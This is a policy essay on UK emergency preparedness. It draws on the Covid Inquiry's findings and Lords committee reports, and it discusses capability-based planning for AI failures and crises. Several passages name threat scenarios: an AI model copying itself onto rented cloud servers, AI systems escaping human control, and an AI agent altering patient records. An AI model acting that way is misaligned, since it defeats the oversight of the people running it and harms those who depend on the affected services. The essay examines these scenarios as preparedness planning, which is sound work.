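When COVID-19 arrived, the UK government had a lead department for pandemics, a worst-case scenario and an estimate of its likelihood, yet the country was ill prepared. In *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) attributes this partly to making one department responsible for an emergency that affected every department. Hallett chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel ministers and officials to give evidence. For this first report, the inquiry called 68 witnesses and identified more than 18,000 relevant documents.

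### A plan for the wrong disease

The two main infectious disease scenarios in the 2019 National Security Risk Assessment were an influenza pandemic that killed 820,000 people in the UK and a newly emerging disease that killed 200. By June 2023 the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19, just over a quarter of the toll in the influenza scenario and over a thousand times the toll in the emerging disease scenario.

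Officials based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, when a coronavirus infected about 8,000 people worldwide, and assumed that basic contact tracing would contain a similar disease. For influenza, they assumed half the population would fall ill, and planned to cope with the illness rather than stop it. Neither plan suited a coronavirus that could spread as widely as influenza. The government would have needed a testing, tracing and isolation system that it could expand quickly.

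Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in the UK's risk assessments that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan, but the government did not produce one, and the Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, is not satisfied that one ever existed. An entry on AI failure in a risk register could give the same false reassurance if officials assumed that hospitals could go back to sorting referrals by hand and nobody tested this.

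Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit that produced the assessments, told the Inquiry that the unit lacked the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. Even with that constraint, one more scenario, in which a coronavirus spread like influenza, would have exposed the gap.

### Nobody assessed the response

The measures against COVID-19 also caused harm. Mark Walport, a former government chief scientific adviser, compared them to a cure with side effects. Children missed months of learning, and hospital waiting lists reached record levels as patients stayed away or could not get treatment. The economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, the largest fall on record, and a government board later attributed part of the fall to lockdown.

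In April 2022, the board also acknowledged that the government's pandemic assessments still did not fully cover the risks of such measures. Before 2020, this gap existed because officials had written the influenza scenario without planning to stop the disease from spreading, so they had no reason to ask what closing schools or businesses would do.

Hallett describes how the harm from a pandemic can return to the health system. The government restricts daily life, borrows to support people who cannot work, and then has less money for healthcare. A health department could estimate the first of these steps fairly well, but it would need the Treasury's help to estimate the other two.

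In July 2019, about five months before the first cases in Wuhan came to light, chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance warned Hammond that the assessment did not capture the connections between risks well enough. She agreed that this was something to explore.

### Whether the lead department was to blame

Hallett considers the lead-department model "fundamentally unsuited" to emergencies that disrupt the whole of government. Her best argument is that a lead department lacks the authority to settle disputes with other departments. If the health department had wanted new health facilities at the border, it would have had to direct the Home Office to build them. If it had wanted financial support for people in isolation, the Treasury might reasonably have objected to the cost. The Cabinet Office, by contrast, can act with the prime minister's authority.

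Former Cabinet Office minister Michael Gove told the Inquiry that "too much was asked of" the health department early in the pandemic, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. The government's own crisis review in February 2022 was less critical, finding that the lead-department model was having "mixed success". It warned that the model can stall in a new kind of crisis that does not fit neatly into one department. Some departments were reluctant to take responsibility, and the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to hand it over. The failure of an AI model used in hospitals, benefits offices and emergency control rooms would be a crisis of this kind.

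However, people within the health system also failed to share information. Emma Reed, an official whose job included pandemic preparedness, told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. The people planning for influenza and those running a programme on other dangerous infections gave too little thought to what they could learn from each other. Assigning a risk to one department therefore doesn't guarantee that its teams will plan together.

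The most serious mistake, leaving out a coronavirus pandemic, did not result mainly from divided planning. Hallett holds both the health department and Hammond's unit in the Cabinet Office responsible for it. She wants to put the Cabinet Office in charge, but since it shared in the mistake, central leadership alone would probably not have prevented it.

The other governments of the UK provide a rough comparison:

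- Scotland's civil service has directorates in place of Whitehall-style departments. Its only risk assessment before the pandemic, published in 2018, largely took the UK's assessment and substituted Scottish population figures.
- In Wales, the first minister had overall responsibility for emergencies. The Welsh government had no national risk register, and its 2019 corporate register covered every kind of emergency with the term "disruption event".
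- Northern Ireland used the lead-department model, and had no ministers from January 2017 to January 2020.

All three relied on the UK government's approach to risk assessment, which is probably why they shared its blind spots. The comparison suggests that a different organisational structure helps little if everyone starts from the same scenario. Divided planning seems to have contributed to the failure to assess knock-on effects, but it seems to have played a less direct part in the choice of the wrong disease.

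Some officials rejected the criticism of the structures. Michael McBride, Northern Ireland's chief medical officer, said that people who worked in the system knew how its parts fitted together. Hallett was not persuaded, because having so many groups could make it hard to find out who was responsible for getting the work done.

Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Australia set up commissions led by experts in fields such as epidemiology and economics. Hallett accepts that these can be quicker and cheaper than a public inquiry, but notes that most cannot compel people to produce documents or testify. The power to compel evidence is valuable for checking whether a plan exists, but a single country's inquiry is still not a good test of cause and effect, because Hallett could not observe how the UK would have fared with the same health service and a different planning system.

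The OECD found that governments made poor use of risk analyses in funding decisions. Hallett similarly criticized the UK for not connecting its risk assessments to what it could do. A government can have this problem whether it plans centrally or by department.

### What the government changed

In January 2025 the UK Government (2025) broadly agreed with Hallett's ten recommendations but rejected or softened several of the most important ones. The Cabinet Office described the position in July 2026.

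| Hallett's recommendation | Government's answer in January 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the lead-department model for whole-system emergencies | Keep it, with a larger role for the Cabinet Office in catastrophic risks | Still in use |
| Stop relying on single worst-case scenarios | Keep them as the benchmark, but show more variations | One worst case for each risk, though pandemic planning covers all five routes of transmission |
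| Analyse how risks combine | Build a digital version of the risk assessment | Rollout to departments due during 2025 and 2026 |
| Hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Hold one in 2025 | Held, the largest the UK has run |
| Create an independent statutory body on preparedness | Accept the need for independent advice and consider how to provide it | Panels with independent chairs review risks |

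The wider range of pandemic scenarios fixes the mistake that Hallett found. The plans now cover diseases that spread through the air, food and water, touch, blood and sex, or insects. But this corrects the planning for only one risk, and someone would have to check whether the scenarios for every other risk are also too narrow.

The UK Government argues that lead departments have the best understanding of a risk and the relationships needed to deal with it. This is persuasive for floods or animal disease, but less so for a shared AI model, because the health department understands referrals, the benefits department understands claims, and the supplier understands the model.

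The Cabinet Office's larger role covers only risks with the highest impact score, so a lead department would still direct preparations for a widespread digital outage. Once an outage began, however, the prime minister could decide to run the response from the centre of government.

The digital risk assessment is probably the most useful change for studying cascades. Ministers and officials can select several risks and see which effects would worsen each other. The government expects that examining a combination of emergencies during a new pandemic will take minutes. A user could combine a flood with a digital outage today, but could examine an AI failure only if the classified assessment included one.

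The National Situation Centre, which the government set up in 2021, built this tool. It has identified or collected more than 700 datasets and can produce analysis at short notice for over 85% of the risks in the classified assessment. The centre could do some of the central monitoring that Suzanne Raine proposed, especially if it also collected figures on wrongly decided cases.

Reorganisation has been less clearly useful. In September 2022 the government split its emergency planning unit into separate teams for long-term resilience and crises. Hallett saw no substantive difference between the old and new systems. In 2025 the Cabinet Office merged the two teams again.

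The Inquiry published a second report, on political decision-making, in November 2025. In its March 2026 reply, the UK Government promised to track its commitments on a dashboard. This should help outsiders see whether departments have finished the work, although departments may complete a weaker action than the one Hallett recommended.

### The House of Lords in November 2026

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion two years after Hallett's report. It describes the UK's plans as largely out of date because they address one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyber attack, and neglect emergencies that happen together or set each other off.

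It also found dozens of resilience committees, strategies and action plans, most of them unconnected, which leads to duplication and little consistency. Hallett had called the arrangements for pandemics "labyrinthine", and the committee's finding suggests that simplifying them has been slow.

The criticism of single-emergency plans is a little too broad. The UK's scenario for a national power outage includes the loss of water and communications, and the government said in 2025 that it was mapping the main knock-on effects of catastrophic risks. The committee's criticism is stronger for combinations of emergencies that are each less than catastrophic, because no one outside government can see how officials have assessed those combinations.

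Private companies are another weak point. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee found that businesses still have only a marginal role in planning, though they run many of the services that would fail. DIGIT's *Is the UK unprepared for major cyber disruption?* (2026) reports that witnesses also warned the committee about shared cloud platforms. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, warned against relying too heavily on overseas platforms that might become unavailable in a crisis.

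The committee wants a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a chief resilience officer at the top level of the civil service. A dedicated minister would have more time for the work. But the health secretary would still control the hospitals, so the new minister would need the prime minister's backing in a dispute, as the Cabinet Office does now.

Another proposal, regular stress tests across sectors, could do more to prepare for AI failures. *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (House of Lords National Resilience Committee, 2026) lists it among the main recommendations. In a simulation, officials could withdraw one AI model from hospitals, benefits offices and control rooms on the same morning and ask each to carry out its emergency plan. The exercise would show whether any of them planned to borrow the same clerks.

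New laws may cover part of the problem. The committee told ministers to "widen the scope of cyber security regulation" beyond the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Tighter security rules would help keep attackers out of a shared model, but they would do less about an error the model had produced since it was installed.

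The government normally has two months to reply to a House of Lords committee, so its reply is due in mid-January 2027. The Cabinet Office had already defended the use of lead departments in July, partly because they provide a clear line of accountability. That argument addresses the complaint about confused leadership better than the complaint about overlapping emergencies.

### How far an AI failure resembles a pandemic

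*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses the influenza plan as a warning about AI. It argues that preparations for one specific scenario rarely work well for another, and that AI failures are too hard to predict for a government to rely on ranking them. It proposes that planning start instead from what a government would need to be able to do.

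They attribute the influenza plan's failure to its neglect of people who spread the disease without symptoms. But Hallett's list of past outbreaks records widespread infection without symptoms in earlier influenza pandemics too, which points to a different explanation. The more basic problem was that officials had not planned to stop the disease from spreading.

The influenza planners were wrong about which disease would come and about what the government would have to do. Planners who prepare only for an AI outage could make the second mistake too, since a systematic error needs a different response.

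Like a pandemic, the failure of a shared AI model can reach every sector, and responsibility for either tends to fall to one department that cannot direct the others. Mengesha and colleagues consider threats much more extreme than a faulty update, including AI systems that escape human control and AI-assisted biological attacks. But the same problem of responsibility can arise however severe the failure is, even when only three departments are involved.

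Nearly twelve weeks passed between the first reports from Wuhan and the UK's lockdown on 23 March 2020, which gave the prime minister and the Cabinet Office time to take over from the health department. A faulty update to an AI system can reach every hospital before officials have time to meet, so departments would have to agree in advance who warns whom. But a systematic error may unfold much more slowly than a pandemic.

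An AI supplier may be able to reverse a bad update within hours, which no company could do with the coronavirus. But the government would depend on that supplier to admit the fault, explain it and fix it. In a small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated how readily governments could use various emergency powers and skills, and they tended to rate those involving private AI infrastructure as less available. The pilot is weak evidence because it covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each. The result is still plausible, since a government can give orders to its own hospitals much more easily than to a foreign technology company.

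A government can turn off an AI model, unlike a virus, but doing so could resemble a lockdown because it stops the original harm by interrupting a service that people need.

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 referrals a day, 100 of them urgent, and its model wrongly ranks 10 of the urgent ones as routine. Staff can read 400 referrals a day by hand.

- If the hospital switches the model off, 600 referrals go unread on the first day, including about 60 urgent ones.
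- If it keeps the model on and staff check 400 of the 910 referrals marked as routine, they should find about 4 of the 10 mistakes. That leaves 6 urgent patients waiting.

On these made-up numbers, switching off the model would leave ten times as many urgent patients waiting. The answer would change if an attacker controlled the model or an AI agent were altering patient records, because the damage might then grow every hour the system ran. Hospitals need to compare the harms of each option before a failure happens. The government had not compared the harm from a disease with the harm from the measures against it before COVID-19, so it had to do so during the pandemic.

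A 2018 briefing for the health secretary put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. There is no comparable record of AI models failing across government.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because three pandemics in a century are too few for a precise estimate. By a standard statistical calculation, they are consistent with a true rate of 0.6 to 8.8 per century, or about a 3% to 36% chance of a pandemic over five years. That range covers likelihood scores of 3, 4 and 5 on the current UK scale. The government's published range for digital resilience failure is about as wide.

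Hallett wants officials to give likelihood less weight because rare events can still do enormous harm. The experience with influenza supports her, since officials had a reasonable estimate of how often pandemics happen, but that estimate did not help them notice that they had planned for only one kind. An estimate for AI would be even less certain, but no government has used uncertainty about pandemics as a reason to leave them off the risk matrix.

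## Preparing capabilities instead of ranking risks

Officials can prepare for AI failures without first agreeing on how likely they are. In capability-based planning, they imagine many different emergencies, work out what the government would have to do in each, and build the capabilities that many of the emergencies require. Defence planners already use this approach, and in August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues proposed a method for applying it to AI.

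### Why likelihood might matter less

Expert forecasts of AI progress differ so widely that ranking AI risks by likelihood could be little better than guesswork. Even the most likely scenario will probably not happen as written. If officials wrote ten scenarios and gave the most likely one a 20% chance, a plan that worked only for that scenario would have an 80% chance of going unused.

It is often easier to find out whether the government could respond to an AI failure than to estimate how likely the failure is. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of this happening, but officials can check today who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and whether anyone has the legal power to make the cloud company shut the model down. If nobody has that power, the government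 has a gap in its ability to respond, whether the chance is 1% or 10%.

The argument is most persuasive for cheap preparations. Naming someone to take charge costs almost nothing, so it is worth doing even for an unlikely emergency. Training thousands of staff to sort cases by hand is expensive, and ministers would reasonably want some idea of how often they would need those staff.

### From scenarios to priorities

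The method has five steps:

1. Choose the types of crisis. The researchers chose four: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI.
2. Pick three two-way questions, or axes, for each type, and write a scenario for every combination of answers.
3. List what a government might need to do. Each capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. There are 65 capabilities in all.
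4. Rate each capability in each scenario, using three yes-or-no tests and two three-point scales.
5. Apply a decision rule that turns the ratings into priorities.

The axes make it harder for planners to write only the scenarios they already worry about:

| Type of crisis | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated or widespread? | Is the harm tangible or intangible? | Has the AI been improving itself? |
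| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological threats | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the user authorised? | Is access concentrated or widespread? |
| Cyber threats | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is access concentrated or widespread? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three axes with two values each give 8 combinations per type, or 32 across the four types. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations seem to have no scenario.

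Raters use the three yes-or-no tests to judge whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score how much the capability would help (negligible, partial or major) and how much harm it would do (low, significant or severe).

Raters also have to decide when the government would act. They look for the earliest moment when it needs the capability, knows to use it, and can reach the target. If a model misranks referrals for eight months before anyone notices, raters start from the discovery, when reopening the cases can undo only some of the harm.

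The ratings below are invented examples for two capabilities in a scenario where the model shared by hospitals, benefits offices and emergency control rooms fails.

| Scenario | Staff who can sort cases by hand | Power to switch the model off |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Major help, low harm | Not needed |
| Systematic error | Partial help, low harm | Partial help, severe harm |
| Attacker controls the model | Partial help, low harm | Major help, significant harm |
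| AI agent alters records | Partial help, low harm | Major help, significant harm |

In the second scenario, switching the model off causes severe harm because the model would have correctly ranked most of the patients left waiting. The highest level of the harm scale includes harm to people who faced little of the original risk.

The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability gives at least partial help without severe harm. Under this rule, the staff score four out of four and the power to switch off scores two. The "decisive-only" rule counts only the scenarios in which a capability gives major help without severe harm. The staff then score one and the power to switch off still scores two, so it ranks above the staff.

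### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and present their rankings as illustrations. A full assessment would rate 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios, which makes 1,820 pairs. With up to five judgements per pair, it could require 9,100 judgements, even if each were made only once.

The researchers judged that governments would usually have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control, at 62%, followed by concentration of power at 57%. It was 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats, where existing institutions could handle more of the response.

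Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. The researchers suggest that, if a larger study confirmed this, a government could start preparing both capabilities before deciding how much risk to accept. But four of the five rules count a capability as soon as it gives partial help, so those four would tend to agree. Under the fifth rule, decisive-only, mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios, or about one of the 28. Containing AI systems already in use counted in 32%, or about nine, the highest share of any capability.

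A ranking is also harder to use because, in some loss-of-control scenarios, the response would fail if any one of 12 capabilities were missing. A government that built only the six highest-ranked ones would still fail, and the researchers accept that a partial set may be useless. This seems less true of ordinary failures, since a hospital with half the clerks it needs can still sort half its referrals.

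### What the scenarios leave out

None of the four types of crisis is a failure that spreads between public services. The paper describes the axes but names only one scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", so another scenario may include such a failure among its consequences. However, none of the axes covers how many services fail or whether they share a supplier.

The selection rule also makes ordinary failures less likely to be included. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of answers, the researchers kept a more severe one. They would probably have chosen a far worse scenario over a faulty update that disrupted hospitals, benefits and emergency calls.

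Officials could fix this by adding a fifth type of crisis, the failure of a shared model. Three suitable axes might be whether the model stops or keeps giving wrong answers, whether one fault hits every service or the failure spreads from one to another, and whether the supplier cooperates. In one of the eight scenarios these axes produce, a hospital's model gives wrong answers, the resulting extra emergency calls overwhelm control rooms, and the supplier denies that anything is wrong. Officials would then need to test the model without the supplier's help, which they might overlook if they planned only for an outage.

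Mengesha and colleagues' criticism that the UK risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away is partly out of date. Guidance for an earlier edition, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, required that a risk could credibly occur within two years. The UK government now applies that limit only to malicious risks, such as an attack that uses AI, and looks five years ahead for accidents, which would include people losing control of an AI system. Neither limit excludes a faulty update, because one could happen at any time.

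### National capability lists

The UK government already assesses its response capabilities, and the Cabinet Office says the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 of them. For the first time, a dedicated team challenged the findings by looking for weaknesses, with support from the Government Office for Science. The assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot see which capabilities fell short.

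Mengesha and colleagues say the UK could currently prepare for a sudden AI emergency only through this assessment, because the risk register treats AI as a chronic risk. The assessment may help less than they suggest, because officials test the 23 capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios, which chronic risks do not have. It might show whether hospitals could cope with a digital outage, but officials would have no particular reason to check who could find and reopen thousands of wrongly decided cases.

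Local assessments have a similar limit. Since September 2024 the government has examined how well local resilience forums could handle floods, fuel shortages, cyber incidents, telecoms failures and several other problems, but the Cabinet Office lists no assessment of AI failures. The Cabinet Office is also reviewing the method behind the national risk assessment, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and plans to start applying the lessons in 2027. Considering several scenarios would bring the risk assessment a little closer to capability-based planning.

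The US experience shows how much depends on the choice of scenarios. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security published a Target Capabilities List derived from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, according to Mengesha and colleagues. If planners only counted scenarios, a capability that helped only against terrorism would score 80%, and one that helped only in the other three would score 20%. Terrorism would get four times the weight without anyone estimating its likelihood. The scenarios dated from the mid-2000s and continued to influence the list long after the threats had changed.

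The UK's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. It describes five ways the world might look, including "Take-off" and "Slow Burn". The report is meant to help policymakers think about how AI could develop, so it does not set out what the government would need to be able to do.

Mengesha and colleagues checked whether their own scenarios could happen in these five worlds. Each could happen in at least two, but most could not happen in "Slow Burn", so much of their planning depends on AI advancing quickly. A faulty update to a shared model needs no advance in AI and could probably happen in any world where several services had already adopted the same model, which makes it a good candidate for early preparation.

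### The October 2026 measures

On 12 October 2026 the UK government announced that it had begun planning for serious incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office expects to need new expertise and capabilities because such incidents could move "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments usually plan for.

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament that those capabilities would have to let officials find the cause of an incident quickly, limit the danger and help anyone it had harmed. This is a small example of capability-based planning, since all three tasks would matter whether an agent had attacked a company or closed hospital referrals by mistake.

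Narayan described "first steps" towards a plan, which the government was developing with the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. These may be the right organisations to stop an agent, but none of them runs hospitals or pays benefits, so someone else would have to say how long a ward could manage without the agent.

The government also extended a programme that uses AI to find security flaws in its own software. Two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments. The programme should make attacks on public services harder.

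Other proposals concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health and energy. Ministers were considering how organisations could report near misses, incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not. These reports would be especially useful when organisations share a model. If one hospital noticed that the model had misread a date format and corrected the rankings in time, its report could prompt the benefits office to check its own cases. Enough reports would also give officials some of the data they now lack for estimating likelihood.

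Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment to the Bill within a week, on 19 October, to help it understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation would set out the details later, after consultation with industry.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Broad powers need limits, but a power to inspect would be valuable if a foreign supplier denied a fault that was harming patients. However, the supplier might not comply.

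The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the Bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Bill would also extend technology providers' duties to tell customers about significant cyber security incidents. If these duties covered the supplier of a shared model, all three services could learn of an attack at the same time. But a programming error that put urgent cases last might not count as a cyber security incident. The government does not appear to have published its plan for AI agent incidents by early December.

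Other governments have moved further on reporting. Mengesha and colleagues list the EU's rules on serious AI incidents, which have applied since August 2026, a California law in force since January 2026, and a New York law due to take effect in January 2027. They point out that a report helps only if the authority that receives it can identify the cause, contain the problem and repair the damage.

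### Exercises

Exercises are the most direct way to test whether a capability exists. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office reported on a national pandemic exercise with three main days and promised a home defence exercise in 2027 that would involve everyone from local responders to ministers. It listed no cross-department exercise on AI failure.

The 2027 exercise could include an AI failure at little extra cost. Home defence planning already covers large cyber attacks by hostile states, so the organisers could have an attacker disable a shared model. They could then repeat part of the exercise with the model running but giving wrong answers, to test whether anyone would notice.

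### Likelihood returns with the budget

A government that uses capability-based planning still has to choose between emergencies. The UK government has announced £4.2 billion for flood defences and over £1 billion for high-containment laboratories. A flood wall does not help during an AI failure, so anyone who moved money between flood defences and preparations for AI failures would be judging which emergency was more likely or more harmful, even if they never wrote that judgement down.

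A decision rule can include the same judgement without stating it. In the example with two capabilities, the power to switch the model off came out ahead under the decisive-only rule, by two scenarios to one. This count treats all four scenarios as equally important. Suppose instead that 90% of failures are outages and the rest are split evenly between the other three scenarios. The staff are then decisive in 90% of failures and the power to switch off in about 7%, so the staff become the better investment.

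Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that weighting every scenario equally is not neutral, but they are reluctant to weight them differently because that would bring back the predictions they are trying to avoid. Their method also ranks capabilities by priority without showing how much money each should get.

A middle course is to ask how likely a scenario would have to be to change the decision. If a fraction *p* of failures are outages and the rest are split evenly, the staff are decisive in *p* of failures and the power to switch off is decisive in 2(1 − *p*)/3. These are equal when *p* is 0.4. Officials who cannot say whether outages make up 60% or 95% of failures can still agree that the share is above 40%, and train the staff first. This method uses likelihood explicitly but requires far less precision than placing a scenario on a risk matrix.

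### Whether general capabilities fit AI

A second objection is that capabilities built for floods and pandemics may be of little use in an AI emergency. A stockpile of medicine, for example, will not stop an AI agent from copying itself. The pilot gives this objection some support, because existing institutions seemed least able to improvise a response to loss of control.

Some politicians want capabilities made specifically for AI. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords have called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. These powers could stop an agent that was altering records, but a hospital that lost its model would still need staff who could take over its work.

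Coordination arrangements are easier to reuse across different emergencies. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check their existing contacts with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators. They cite research by the think tank Chatham House, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, when they needed to have them in place beforehand. For an AI model shared by several services, a first step could be a list of people to call, at any hour, at the supplier and in each service that uses the model.
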